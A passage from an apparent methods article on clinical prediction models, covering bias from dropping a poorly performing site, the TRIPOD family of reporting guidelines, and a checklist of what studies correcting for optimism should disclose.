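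Collins and colleagues mention that poor results at one site could lead researchers to drop it and develop a new model. Dropping the site can be reasonable if it recorded its data differently. But the average performance across the other nine sites would then be too optimistic for new hospitals, some of which may resemble the dropped site.

### What a report should disclose

TRIPOD is the main guideline for reporting clinical prediction models. It requires researchers to describe the type of model, every step in building it and the method of internal validation. TRIPOD+AI updated it in 2024 to cover both regression and machine learning. TRIPOD-Cluster covers data from several sites, and TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, covers studies of large language models.

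Smith and colleagues cite a review in which only 3 of 129 articles on molecular markers in cancer had corrected for optimism. A corrected figure is also hard to judge without some details of how the researchers got it:

- The number of patients, events and candidate parameters, including parameters they dropped, and the assumptions behind the sample size.
- Which steps they repeated in each resample, and which decisions they made by eye and couldn't repeat.
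- How many models, settings and splits they tried, and how often anyone scored the test set.
- Apparent and corrected performance side by side, for calibration as well as the AUC.
- How they calculated the interval, and whether it describes the fitted model, the procedure or a new site.
- The number of folds, repeats or bootstrap samples, and how much the result changed when they ran the same analysis again.
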